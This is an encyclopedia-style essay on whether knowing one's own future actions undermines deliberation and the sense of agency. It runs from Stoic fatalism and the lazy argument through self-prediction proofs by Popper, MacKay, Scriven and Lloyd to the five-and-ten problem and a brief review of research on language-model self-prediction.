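# Does knowing one's own future actions erode the sense of self-control?

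## What the question asks

Foreknowledge of one's own actions means knowing, before acting, what one will do. Everyone has a little of it. Philosophers have argued since antiquity over whether such knowledge leaves an agent anything to choose, and psychologists have more recently studied the feeling of control that goes with choosing. The worry connecting the two is that an agent who knew enough about herself might stop feeling that she decides anything and feel that she is only watching herself act.

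Suppose a woman knows on Monday, and doesn't merely expect, that she will sign a contract for a new job on Friday. Before then, she could reread the terms, talk to friends, have second thoughts, or accept a quicker but worse offer. The question is whether knowing that she will sign makes her feel less in control of what she does in those days.

### How she might know

The answer depends a good deal on where the knowledge comes from. If the signer decided on Sunday what she will do on Friday, she does not have to study herself to find out. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in 1957 that we know our own actions in this way, without observation or inference, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* recounts. Something similar seems to hold for actions we have decided on but not yet done. This kind of foreknowledge depends on the intention behind it, so if the signer changes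 her mind on Wednesday, it turns out that she never knew what she would do on Friday.

Or she may have evidence about her character or the mechanism that produces her choices, such as a twenty-year record of accepting every offer of this kind. She is then engaged in self-prediction, which means forming a belief, certain or only probable, about one's own future choice or action. Cicero's *De Fato*, a dialogue on fate from 44 BCE (trans. H. Rackham, 1942), gives an example of such evidence. Zopyrus, who claimed to read people's whole characters from their bodies and faces, pronounced Socrates stupid and addicted to women. Cicero allows that faults like these may have natural causes, but he thinks getting rid of them depends on "will, effort, training". On his view, the evidence shows the signer her inclinations, and she can still resist them. How far she can do so is open to question, because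 a complete enough body of evidence would also cover her will, effort and training.

The remaining possibility is that she learns she will sign from a report, such as an oracle's words, a brain scan, or a proof worked out from a full description of how she is built. She has to trust the source but doesn't need to understand why she will sign. The source, however, must have got the knowledge from somewhere. Carneades, a sceptical philosopher of the second century BCE, raised this problem for oracles. According to Cicero, he held that even Apollo could not foretell an event unless causes already in nature made it necessary, and so could not have foretold that Oedipus would kill his father. If Carneades was right, a reliable report on Monday that she will sign on Friday is possible only if the causes of her signing are already in place. A report is therefore more unsettling than a decision,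 because it suggests that something settled the matter before she began to think about it.

### What she might lose

To deliberate is to weigh reasons for and against options in order to settle what to do. Aristotle described it as working through the possible means to an end until one finds the best, and he pointed out that nobody deliberates about mathematical truths, the motions of the heavens or the past (*Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Once the signer knows that she will sign on Friday, her signature may seem to be another thing she can't deliberate about. Deliberation seems to need open alternatives, meaning actions the agent believes she could do or not do, depending on what she decides. Whether refusing is still an open alternative for someone certain that she will sign depends on what she can coherently think, and measuring her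 feelings won't settle it.

Whether the signer feels in control is a separate question. The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes it from the fact of agency (who did what) and the judgment of agency (what someone concludes about who did what). The feeling comes in degrees and can be wrong. People sometimes feel that they have done something they have not done, and sometimes do something without feeling responsible for the outcome. Patients with anarchic hand syndrome, which can follow damage to the middle of the frontal lobes, make movements towards nearby objects and experience those movements as involuntary. The signer might therefore deliberate, decide and sign normally, and still feel as if the pen were moving by itself. Experiments are needed to tell whether foreknowledge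 would have that effect, and psychologists have been measuring the feeling since the late 1990s.

She might also lose willpower, the capacity to keep to a plan or preference against temptation. She will need it on Wednesday, when the quicker offer arrives, and again on Thursday night, when staying in her old job looks comfortable. The Greeks called its failure *akrasia*, doing what one believes to be bad in order to gratify a desire. Foreknowledge could plausibly steady her, since wavering would be pointless, or lead her to relax the effort that was going to get her to Friday. Cicero hints at this danger when he discusses Stilpo, a philosopher naturally fond of drink and women, whose friends said he had mastered these desires so completely by study that nobody ever saw him drunk. Cicero adds that if divination really proved the existence of fate, it would do away with will, effort and training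 altogether.

In ordinary English, "self-control" covers both willpower and the feeling of agency, so the question about foreknowledge is ambiguous. A person can have one without the other. A man who has sworn off cigarettes and lights one has given in to temptation, but he has no doubt that he lit it. Someone else may keep to a strict diet for months in a daze, constantly feeling that her life is running on without her. In a related dispute in the philosophy of action, David Velleman held that the usual causal theory of action captures only defective cases, unwitting or halfhearted ones, and leaves out the agent's participation. Alfred Mele replied that the agent does take part in such cases, only defectively, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that one can then trace the defect to a missing capacity, such as self-control. Mele's description fits the smoker better, because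 he takes part in the action but lacks willpower.

The dieter's experience is closer to dissociation, a disruption of the normal integration of experience, memory, identity and control of action. The form that matters most for foreknowledge is depersonalization, in which people feel detached from their thoughts or actions, as if watching them from outside. Depersonalization involves much more than having nothing left to deliberate about, since people who have made up their minds are also in that position and most of them feel fine.

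### Determinism is a different thesis

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including choices. Compatibilism is the view that free choice can exist even if determinism is true. Neither is a claim about what anyone knows. Even in a deterministic world, it might be impossible for anyone to foresee what will happen on Friday. And a signer who has firmly made up her mind may well know what she will do, whether or not determinism is true.

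Carneades held that a statement such as "she will sign on Friday" can be true on Monday, and indeed from all eternity, simply because she does sign on Friday, even if no cause yet exists that will make her sign. Epicurus thought a statement about the future could be true now only if causes sufficient to bring the event about already existed. To keep the future open, he denied that every such statement is either true or false, and he claimed that atoms occasionally swerve without a cause. The Stoics agreed with Epicurus about the link between truth and causes, but they concluded that every statement about the future is true or false and that everything that happens has causes reaching back without end. Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BCE, defined fate as an unbroken chain of consequences, yet according to Aulus Gellius's *Noctes Atticae* (in the 1927 translation),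 he maintained that we have control over our plans and decisions.

### The lazy argument

His opponents had an argument ready for anyone who tried to hold both of those views. Philosophers call it the lazy or idle argument, because a person who accepted it would never do anything. Ferreira (2012), in *Is Diogenianus ... a Source for Chrysippus' Reply to the Idle Argument?*, sets out its form, which in the traditional example of a sick man runs as follows:

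1. If it is fated that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is fated that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. Either it is fated that you will recover or it is fated that you will not.
4. Therefore there is no point in calling a doctor.

Ferreira points out that "whether or not" means different things in the two opening premises. In the premise about recovery, it means that you would get well even without the doctor, so the doctor is not necessary. In the premise about not recovering, it means that you would stay ill even with the doctor, so the doctor is not sufficient. Together the premises imply that calling the doctor is useless. Cicero observes that one can replace "fate" with "it has been true from all eternity that you will recover" and reason in the same way. So anyone who thinks that there are truths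 about the future, not only the Stoics, has to explain what is wrong with the argument.

Chrysippus replied that some facts are simple and others complex. If it is fated that Laius will have a son, Oedipus, we can't add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman", because the birth comes about through the intercourse. Similarly, if Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, it doesn't follow that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent. The patient's recovery may also be fated to come about through the doctor's visit, in which case the visit is fated too. Chrysippus called such events co-fated. His best example survives only in a report by a hostile writer, Diogenianus. Someone predicts that a boxer, Hegesarchus, will come out of a match without taking a blow. It would be absurd to expect Hegesarchus to fight with his arms down because of that prediction, since the forecaster made it because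 he guards himself so well.

It is a mistake to infer "this will happen whatever I do" from "this will happen". For the signer, the mistake would be to infer "I will sign whatever I decide" from "I will sign". "I will sign" is about what actually happens, while "I will sign whatever I decide" is also about what would happen in other cases, such as if she read the small print on Wednesday and decided against the job. It can be true both that she will sign and that she would not sign if she decided against it, whether or not determinism is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on ancient theories describes a very similar case, in which a man thinks over a job offer and accepts. Even if he was fated to accept, it does not follow that he would have accepted without thinking it over.

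Chrysippus's reply is weak because it is unclear how to tell a simple fact from a complex one. Cicero's example of a simple fact is that Socrates will die on a certain day. O'Keefe (2024), in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, calls this a poor example because the day of Socrates' death depends on what Socrates does. David Sedley defends it on the grounds that if Socrates had escaped from prison, he might have fallen ill while fleeing and died on the same day anyway. Susanne Bobzien objects that this defense lets the lazy patient use his excuse again, since he can now say that perhaps his own death is a simple fact. Ferreira suggests that "simple" and "complex" apply to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, and that a vaguer description is compatible with more ways for the event to come about.

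That suggestion helps in the contract case. Suppose she learns from the report only that her signature will be on the page by Friday evening. She might sign because she likes the terms, or someone might hold her hand and force the pen. Her thinking matters only in the first case, and she can't tell from the prediction which it will be. If the report also includes the fact that she will sign because she has compared the offers and prefers this one, she has no grounds for calling the comparison pointless.

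Carneades raised a deeper objection, which applies even if calling the doctor does some good. He argued that if antecedent causes bring about everything, then all events are closely connected and happen by necessity, and nothing is in our power. Since something is in our power, he concluded, not everything happens by fate. The Stoics answered that an action can be in our power, and can have effects, even if we are not free to choose its opposite. This dispute is about compatibilism, and a person can side with Carneades in it and still reject the lazy argument. Hildebrandt argues that a later version of the lazy argument, by the Aristotelian Alexander of Aphrodisias, escapes Chrysippus's reply.

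A modern version of the argument goes back to Michael Dummett in 1964, and Bledin uses decision theory to rebut it in *Fatalism and the Logic of Unconditionals*. The sirens sound in wartime London while you are at supper. A fatalist argues that if you are going to be killed, you are better off staying where you are, since you will die either way and may as well finish eating, and that if you are not going to be killed, you are again better off staying. He concludes that you are better off staying. Bledin accepts both premises when they are read as first supposing the outcome known and then asking what is best. He also accepts that "whether or not you are going to be killed, you are better off staying" follows from them. But he rejects the last step, from there to the plain advice to stay, because what you are better off doing depends on your information, and you do not know whether you will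 be killed.

Bledin's numbers show how much the ignorance matters. Life is worth 100, death −100, and the trouble of going to the shelter −1. Three possibilities are equally likely: a large bomb, which kills you wherever you are; a small one, which kills you only if you stay; and no bomb. Going to the shelter has an expected value of (−101 + 99 + 99)/3, or about 32, and staying has one of (−100 − 100 + 100)/3, or about −33, so you should go. But if you knew for certain that you were going to be killed, staying would be better by 1, because it would save you the trouble of going.

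So Bledin's remedy is for people who do not know their future. The sick man in Cicero knows only that he is fated either to recover or not to, whereas the signer knows what she will do. Chrysippus's reply is still a reason for her not to conclude that her decision makes no difference, because she foresees her own act, and that act may well come about through her deciding. But the reply does not explain how she can go about deciding when she already knows what she will do.

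The ancient debate was about what follows logically from a truth about the future. Since the 1950s, philosophers have asked whether an agent can work out or know her own decision before she makes it, and since the 1970s, decision theorists have asked whether she can even give it a probability. Psychologists began to measure the feeling of agency in the laboratory in the late 1990s. Since 2008, they have also tested what happens to people who are told that someone can predict their behavior or that they are not free.

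## Can an agent work out its own decision in advance? Arguments since 1950

We have so far assumed that the signer has foreknowledge, but she might not be able to get it if she hasn't made up her mind and has to work out what she will do from facts about herself. People usually fail at this because they know too little about themselves or think too slowly. An agent with a complete description of itself and an enormous computer would not have these limits, but several philosophers and scientists have argued since 1950 that even such an agent would sometimes fail. If it always failed, there would be little point in asking how this kind of foreknowledge would feel.

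### Popper's predicting machines

In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that even a machine obeying the deterministic laws of classical physics could not predict everything about its own future. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, divide his case into three arguments. Two of them are that the machine would have to describe its own describing, and that it could not hold enough information about itself to make accurate predictions. The other draws on Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that a consistent formal system containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper imagined a machine that will be asked tomorrow whether all the information it then holds is consistent. He argued that because the machine won't be able to settle that question then, it can't work out today whether it will have an answer.

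Rummens and Cuypers reply that a better machine could refuse mathematical questions and print an error message, which it could easily predict. The arguments about self-description are sounder, but they have little bearing on a single decision. An astronomer can predict Jupiter's position without allowing for the gravitational pull of her own calculations, and the signer may likewise be able to predict her signature without knowing the state of every cell in her brain.

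Popper gave a simpler argument in a 1957 preface: nobody can anticipate today what they will know only tomorrow. *Can we predict the future course of history?* retells the argument. Anyone who had understood in 1957 what the internet would be and how it would work would have made that discovery then. Carl Ginet soon made a similar claim about decisions. But the internet example only shows that foreseeing a discovery means making it early, which people sometimes do.

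### MacKay's sealed forecast

Donald MacKay, a British physicist who moved into neuroscience, asked what a person could believe about her own choice rather than what a machine could calculate. In 1960 he assumed for the sake of argument that the brain is fully deterministic. A scientist might then scan the signer's brain on Monday, calculate that she will sign on Friday, and seal the forecast in an envelope. If she never sees the forecast, it comes true. But if she reads and believes it, her brain changes, because a belief is a brain state, and the scan no longer describes the brain that will decide. The scientist could instead calculate a forecast that will be right if she believes it. That forecast might be wrong if she doesn't, so she would not be mistaken to reject it. MacKay concluded that her choice is "logically indeterminate" until she makes it.

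MacKay's critics, among them Adolf Grünbaum, thought this went too far. MacKay counted a prediction as true only if it would come true whether or not the person saw or believed it, and he accepted that by this standard no statement about a future human action is true or false. Rummens and Cuypers find the standard highly implausible, because what people do often depends on what they learn beforehand. The sealed forecast was true, but MacKay does show that a forecast can be true while sealed and still give her no good reason to believe it once she has read it.

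The forecast may also stay correct after she reads it. Let f(P) be what she does when someone shows her the forecast P. A forecast she has seen is correct only if P = f(P), which is how Rummens and Cuypers write the condition. If the signer likes the job and doesn't care about forecasts, she signs whatever the forecast is, so "she will sign" is correct. A fatalist who always does what is forecast makes every forecast correct. Alvin Goldman's "book of life", an imaginary biography that its subject can read in advance without making it false, needs the equation to have a solution for every action that reading the book affects. Rummens and Cuypers call such a book a quirky exception. For a single choice, though, solutions are probably common. For example, most people who read that they were going to have coffee with breakfast would still have it.

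### The counterpredictive agent

The equation has no solution for a counterpredictive agent, one who does the opposite of any prediction of her action that she sees. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that it can be impossible to predict such an agent even if nobody shows her anything. He set three conditions:

1. She chooses rationally among at least two options.
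2. She cares more about surprising the predictor than about the difference between her best option and her worst.
3. She knows all the information the predictor has, and she has time to work out what follows from it before she must choose.

The second condition is hard to meet. If the new job is worth 10 to the signer and her old one 4, a successful surprise has to be worth more than 6. If it is worth 7, a forecast that she will sign makes staying worth 11 (4 + 7) and signing worth 10, so she stays. A forecast that she will stay makes signing worth 17 (10 + 7) and staying worth 4, so she signs.

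Suppose the predictor's information implies that she will sign. She can draw the same conclusion, so she stays instead, which makes the conclusion false. Scriven concluded that the information must either contain an error or imply nothing about her choice. Expecting her defiance and reversing his forecast doesn't help the predictor, because she works out his final forecast and defies that one.

To convince doubters that someone could defy every prediction, Scriven offered to prove it on himself. A predictor guesses whether he will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and Scriven turns it the other way. A blind guess has one chance in two of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have said, so after ten rounds the chance that he has never defied the correct prediction is less than one in a thousand. Scriven admits that the feat is fairly trivial, and one can easily program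 a computer to do the same, so it is no evidence of any special freedom.

Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found a hidden premise in the proof. The predictor's failure matters only if he has enough computing power to finish his calculation, and the agent can be sure of defying him only if she has enough to repeat it. But his calculation has to take account of hers, and hers has to duplicate his, so how much each needs depends on how much the other has. Scriven assumed that both could have enough at once. Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to believe it. If only the predictor finishes, the agent can't set out to defy his prediction, because she never finds out what it is. If he doesn't finish, he can only guess. They grant that for every predictor there could be an agent who defeats him, but they deny that one agent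 could defeat every predictor unless she could calculate forever, which they don't think possible even in principle.

Rummens and Cuypers avoid the premise by requiring the predictor to print a forecast at a fixed time and show it to the agent, who then only has to read one word instead of calculating anything. If the predictor prints "stay" whenever it can't find a forecast that will hold, the agent reads it and signs. Everyone could have known beforehand that she would. The predictor itself had the correct answer but couldn't print it without making it wrong.

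An agent who predicts herself can't escape this way, because she can't know the prediction and also keep it from herself. The Compatibility Premise doesn't help her either, since she doesn't need a second calculation to find out the result of the first. So she can't correctly foresee her choice while she is disposed to defy every prediction.

Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, describes Bob, a rebel who meets a machine that predicts people's actions with 99 percent accuracy when they haven't seen its predictions. Bob does an action if the machine gives it a probability below 50 percent, and otherwise doesn't. Askell shows that three assumptions can't all hold: that some process accurately predicts every process, that some process always defies the prediction fed into it, and that someone successfully runs the second with the first inside it. People give up the first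 assumption in response to the halting problem, a theorem about computer programs with a similar structure. They usually give up the second in the case of a time traveler who sets out to kill his own grandfather. Askell thinks giving up the second might also be defensible when Bob predicts himself. If he can't help forming an accurate prediction between intending to act and acting, he will never manage to rebel.

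She concludes that deliberation sometimes limits prediction, which is weaker than the claim that nobody can assign a probability to an option they are still weighing. This limit doesn't worry her much, because the predictions that fail are ones that affect what they predict.

Bob can defeat even a forecast in percentages, but only because his response jumps at 50 percent. Suppose instead that his chance of acting fell steadily from 90 percent, when the machine announced a 0 percent chance, to 10 percent, when it announced 100. An announcement of 50 percent would then be exactly right. Herbert Simon had proved that an exact forecast of a group's behavior can in principle be published and still be correct, and Scriven replied that this fails if many voters switch sides as soon as the predicted winner changes. Someone who is only a little contrary can therefore know the odds of her own action,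 even if she can't know for certain what she will do.

### Lloyd's two proofs

An agent with no wish to defy a prediction may still be unable to foresee her decision if the calculation is too hard. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, tries to show that this difficulty is inherent in deciding. He calls anything that answers yes-or-no questions a decider and models each one as a Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealized computer with unlimited memory. One can write a decider's program as a number, d, and a question as a number, k. Given a question, the decider answers Yes, answers No, or runs forever.

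Turing had proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will ever stop. Lloyd applies this result, known as the halting problem, to decisions. If a program could always predict what any decider would do with any question, one could build a decider that takes a number k and runs the predictor to find out what decider number k does when given k. The new decider answers No if the prediction is Yes, and Yes if the prediction is No or "never answers". When it is given its own number, the prediction is wrong. So no program can correctly predict every decider's answer to every question.

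That proof allows everyone unlimited time, whereas real deciders have deadlines. If silence at the deadline counts as No, then a fully general predictor does exist, since it can simply run the decider until the deadline and see what happens. Lloyd's second proof, based on a theorem by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, concerns how long such a predictor must take. It goes as follows:

1. Every decider has a time limit of T steps, where T depends on the length of its program and of the question.
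2. Let f(d, k) be the answer that decider d gives to question k within its limit. Suppose, for contradiction, that some method always computes f within T steps.
3. Define a new decider by g(k) = NOT f(k, k). It finds out what decider k says about its own number and says the opposite. If f is computable within the limit, so is g, and g therefore appears somewhere on the list of time-limited deciders.
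4. Now give g its own number. Since f is right about every decider, g(g) = f(g, g). By definition, g(g) = NOT f(g, g). Both can't be true, so no method always computes f within T steps.

For example, suppose decider 1 outputs Yes for odd numbers, decider 2 outputs Yes for numbers above 2, decider 3 outputs Yes for every number, and g is decider 4.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
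|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Decider 2 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Decider 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decider 4 (g) | No | Yes | No | ? |

On the diagonal, deciders 1 to 3 answer Yes, No and Yes to their own numbers, so g answers No, Yes and No and differs from each decider at that decider's number. At question 4, g's answer must be the opposite of the one the method predicts for g, so any prediction the method delivers in time is wrong.

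A slower method can still be right. If g is still waiting for the prediction when its deadline passes, its failure to answer counts as No, and the method can then report No. So the decider whose decision comes before the method's prediction is one that uses up its time trying to predict itself so that it can do the opposite. (Reversing the answer takes g a little extra time, which Lloyd ignores.) Hartmanis and Stearns showed that on the order of T² steps are enough for such a method.

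### What the proofs leave open

The second proof shows that any general method of predicting deciders must take longer to predict some of them than they take to decide. It doesn't rule out an agent foreseeing an easy choice. Anyone who has read decider 3's program knows that it will say Yes, and decider 3 could know this too if it could read the program. Even a slow decider can be easy to predict. If a program counts to a billion and then says Yes, a reader can predict its answer without doing the counting.

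The proof also does not rule out a faster predictor outside the agent. The theorem concerns the number of computational steps rather than the time they take, so a machine that runs a thousand times as fast as the signer's brain could repeat all her steps and finish before she does.

Lloyd often claims more than this. He writes that anyone who wants to know a decision beforehand "has to put in at least as much effort as the decider", and elsewhere that this holds on average. The counting program is a counterexample to the first claim. The second doesn't follow from his proof, which constructs one hard-to-predict decider and doesn't establish anything about the average one. He also proposes a test of whether someone is likely to believe she has free will. She asks herself whether she is a decider, reasons in a way that a computer could simulate, can model her own behavior, and can predict her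 own decisions. Lloyd says that anyone who answers yes to all four is lying. He is right if the last question is about every decision she will ever make, but she may be telling the truth if it is about most of them.

For example, Lloyd and his wife went to the same restaurant in Santa Fe for lunch for years. He would study the menu for a long time, feel that anything was possible, and then always order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew what he would order, and she surely didn't simulate his brain to predict it. Lloyd could have known too if he had kept a list of his orders. His uncertainty may well explain why he felt free, but it didn't follow from the theory of computation.

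Lloyd also imagines a computer that simulates a person's brain faster than the brain runs and shows her the decision before she reaches it. He thinks that seeing her carefully considered decision as a "fait accompli" would be demoralizing even if it left her sense of free will intact. As a consolation, he adds, she could let the computer make all her decisions from then on. He gives no evidence about how people would react, and being demoralized is different from feeling that one's hand moves by itself. MacKay's argument also applies here, because she might still change her mind if the simulation left out the moment when she saw the result.

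Lloyd's stronger claims would be closer to the truth if every successful prediction had to reproduce the decider's own reasoning. In *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, Krumm and Müller (2021) conjecture that this is usually so, a property they call computational sourcehood. They imagine John Smith, who on some mornings remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. The night before, scientists scan him and his apartment and lock the scan in a safe with a powerful computer, which simulates what he will do. If the simulation finishes before breakfast, they can show him a prediction. If it finishes later, they can open the safe in front of him and tell him that his thoughts that morning had no influence on what happened inside it.

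Krumm and Müller argue that the two outcomes should have the same bearing on whether John is free, so the speed of the prediction can't matter. They ask whether the computer had to represent his memory of his wife to predict the omelette. If it made the prediction in some unrelated way, John has reason to worry. If it had to represent his thoughts, the safe contained another copy of him, and one can still call him the source of his decision.

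Krumm and Müller conjecture that any universal computer, meaning one that can reproduce the output of every other computer, does so for most programs by some form of step-by-step simulation. The universal machines in standard textbooks work this way. Krumm and Müller couldn't prove the conjecture in general, and they spend much of their paper looking for the right way to state it. Even if it is true, it covers only most programs, so a particular cook might be an exception.

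If the conjecture holds for people, an agent that computed its own decision in advance would usually have to work through its own reasons to do so. It would know on Monday what it was going to do on Friday because it had, in effect, deliberated on Monday. Such foreknowledge is much closer to knowing what one will do because one has decided than to hearing it from an oracle.

### Proving what one will do

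An idealized agent that knows its own program might try to prove a theorem about its own action. Researchers have found that this can go badly wrong in a puzzle called the five-and-ten problem. The agent may take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and obviously should take the ten. It searches for proofs about what it will get if it takes each bill, then acts on what it finds.

In formal logic, however, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. An agent that acted on a proof of the statement S, "if I take the five, I get five dollars, and if I take the ten, I get nothing", would take the five. Both halves of S would then be true, the first because the agent gets five dollars and the second because it doesn't take the ten. If this reasoning can be carried out in the agent's formal system, the system can prove that if S is provable, S is true. According to a theorem that Martin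 Löb published in 1955, a system that can prove this about a statement can prove the statement itself. S is therefore provable, and an agent that finds this proof before anything better takes the five, even though S is true only because the agent makes that choice.

The agent goes wrong because it becomes certain of its choice too early. Once it can prove that it won't take the ten, it can prove anything about what would happen if it did, so comparing the two bills becomes pointless. The agent could still pick up the ten, but it no longer treats doing so as an option in its reasoning.

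One remedy is to make the agent counterpredictive toward its own proofs. Before it compares the bills, it looks for a proof that it won't take the five or that it won't take the ten. If it finds one, it immediately does what it has proved it won't do. A consistent system therefore can't contain any such proof. It can't contain a proof of S either, because the agent can prove from the rules of the game that taking the ten brings ten dollars, and together with S this would imply that it doesn't take the ten. The agent can then compare the bills properly and never has to act against a proof, but it can't prove in advance what it will do.

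Nesov (2024), in *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do*, imagines a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, showing you a formal proof of what you are going to do. You check the proof and find no mistake. Nesov holds that you can still ignore it and decide for yourself. If you do something else, the situation in which you saw a correct proof never actually occurs. The proof becomes the reason for your action only if you are the kind of agent that defers to proofs, which he says is "no way to live". The discussion under the essay connects this with the remedy for the five-and-ten problem, known there as the chicken rule or "playing chicken with the universe".

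One commenter objected that people often wrongly believe they can ignore things, and that saying you will ignore the proof doesn't make it true. Another suggested that the superintelligence could search for a proof that would lead you, once you saw it, to do exactly what it predicted, which amounts to solving P = f(P). A further objection was that anyone who controls all your circumstances can make your decisions serve his goals, even if you are the one who makes them, just as someone who lights the gas under a kettle controls whether the water boils without directing what happens inside it.

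Nesov answers that when manipulation is strong enough, you are no longer there to decide. A commenter asked what this "you" is, and whether it would come back if the superintelligence disappeared. Without an answer, the claim that your decisions always remain yours is nearly true by definition. A more modest claim survives the objections. A proof that the signer will sign can be correct only if she signs after seeing it. If she signs because she likes the terms, the proof depends on her reasons, much as the forecast about the boxer Hegesarchus depended on his keeping his guard up.

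### Language models

Researchers can measure self-prediction directly in large language models. The standard test, which Binder and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains one model to predict its own behavior and a second model, on the same data, to predict the first. If the first does better, it seems to have privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer lacks. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports such a test on two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training made them substantially better at predicting their own answers, but each model's answers were predicted just as well by the other, so they may have known themselves only as an outside observer would, the way Lloyd's wife knew his order. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers evidence for privileged access, since models' explanations of their own answers were more useful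 for predicting those models than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. That advantage may come partly from a model being more similar to itself than to any other, an objection that *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a further negative result, in which models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is, than that of other models. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to make choices using randomly chosen weights, then asked them how heavily they had weighed each factor. Their reports correlated with the real weights at .54 and .50, against .10 and −.01 for models without the training, but they may have been recalling a stored fact about themselves rather than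 observing how they decided.

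## Can one decide what one already knows one will do? The debate of 1957 to 1996

The proofs about self-prediction don't rule out foreseeing an ordinary choice. Suppose the signer knows on Monday that she will sign on Friday, and she has no wish to defy the forecast. Can she still decide to sign, or can she only wait for it to happen? Philosophers debated this question from the late 1950s to the 1990s, at first about people and later mostly about God. An all-knowing agent is the hardest case because it has no ignorance that could leave room for a decision.

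### Knowing by deciding

A person can know what she will do because she has decided to do it. In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe compared "I am going to be sick" with "I am going to take a walk". People back up the first with evidence, such as feeling queasy, and the second with reasons for going, such as wanting some air. She also imagined a man going round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's record doesn't match the basket, the record is wrong, but if the shopper's list doesn't match it, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by crossing out "butter" and writing "margarine".

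A signer who made up her mind on Sunday knows what she will do on Friday because she has decided it, as the shopper does. This knowledge can't interfere with her decision, because it depends on her having already decided. The difficulty arises when she knows what she will do from evidence, as the detective does, but hasn't yet made up her mind.

Stuart Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart argued in 1958 that one can be certain of what one will do either on the basis of evidence or by having decided, which requires no evidence. They thought that anyone who claims to be certain on the basis of evidence implies that the action is to some degree involuntary. That seems right about a smoker who says he knows he will have lit a cigarette by noon, since he sounds as if he has given up on himself. It is less plausible for a mother who knows from long experience that she will say yes when her son asks for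 money, since she may still be willing to give it.

Ginet argued in 1962 that it is conceptually impossible for a person to know what she will decide before she decides. The philosopher Tomis Kapitan reports in *Can God Make up His Mind?* (1984) that Ginet took deciding to move a person from uncertainty into a kind of knowledge. If the signer already knows on Monday how she will decide on Wednesday, she can't make that transition. Ginet concluded that decisions have no causes, since someone who knew the causes of her decision could work it out in advance. But the same reasoning would prove that scientific discoveries have no causes, because nobody can discover what they already know.

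In 1964 Richard Taylor made a similar argument about deliberation. Lee, in *Taylor's Deliberation Argument*, sets it out in three premises:

1. People are able to deliberate about their own future actions.
2. Nobody can deliberate about an action if it is possible to find out in advance whether he will do it.
3. Determinism, if true, would make it possible to find this out about any action.

Only knowledge that a person actually has could stop her from deliberating, so the mere possibility of knowing her choices beforehand doesn't show that determinism is false. Suppose that MacKay's sealed forecast is lying on the signer's desk. She could find out what she will do by opening the envelope, but while it stays shut she can weigh the terms as well as anyone else. The limits on self-prediction also make it doubtful that determinism would always allow people to know their choices beforehand.

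Pendergraft's *Against deliberation restrictions* discusses Taylor's examples, which are about actual knowledge and are harder to answer. A governor would sound absurd if he announced that, as a result of his forthcoming deliberations, he was going to reprieve Smith. A groom who sees the preparations for his wedding all around him can't both take them as reliable signs that he is about to be married and deliberate about whether to marry. Taylor thought deliberating about a known outcome would be a sham.

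### The book of life

Goldman's 1968 article contains a story about a man with detailed knowledge of this kind, which Futility Closet's *Future Perfect* (2012) quotes at length. The narrator finds an old library book with his own name as the title. It describes his childhood correctly and even revives memories he had lost. The entry for 3:03, the current time, describes him reading the book. He decides to prove the book wrong, so he turns to the entry for 3:21, which reads "He is reading this sentence", and closes the book so that he won't be reading it then. After a while he opens it again at an earlier passage and becomes absorbed in memories. He remembers his plan at 3:21, but thinks the entry was for 3:19. He looks for it to make sure that he has refuted it, and so reads the sentence at the predicted time.

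Goldman wanted to show that a deterministic world containing true predictions of people's actions could look very much like ours. The story is less useful for the question about deciding, because the narrator decides not to do what the book predicts and then does it anyway by mistaking the time.

David Hunt's *Omniprescient Agency* (1992) retells a later version, from a 1970 book by Goldman, that is closer to the signer's case. The reader has found so many of the predictions true that he trusts them completely. The last one is that he will kill himself in five years. He believes it, although his life is going well and he has no intention of killing himself. He forms the intention only after his circumstances have become much worse. If this story makes sense, someone can know that he will do something intentionally long before he intends to do it. Goldman nevertheless agreed with Taylor that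 nobody can deliberate about something he already knows will happen.

### La Croix and Quinn on an all-knowing agent

In 1976 Richard La Croix argued that a being who has always known every future event cannot make decisions, has no free will and acts only from necessity. Kapitan condenses the argument about decisions as follows. Anyone who decides to do something must, at some earlier time, not have known whether she would decide to do it. God always knows this, so God never decides. La Croix assumed that God exists in time and that one can know future decisions.

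Philip Quinn pointed out in a 1978 reply that "God never decides" doesn't imply "God cannot decide". He suggested that God might have made every decision at the first moment of time, when there was no earlier time at which to be ignorant. He also denied that people have to be ignorant of their decisions beforehand. Suppose Smith knows that if White invites him to a concert tomorrow morning, he will then decide to go. Smith now learns that White is going to invite him, so by a simple inference he knows today what he will decide tomorrow.

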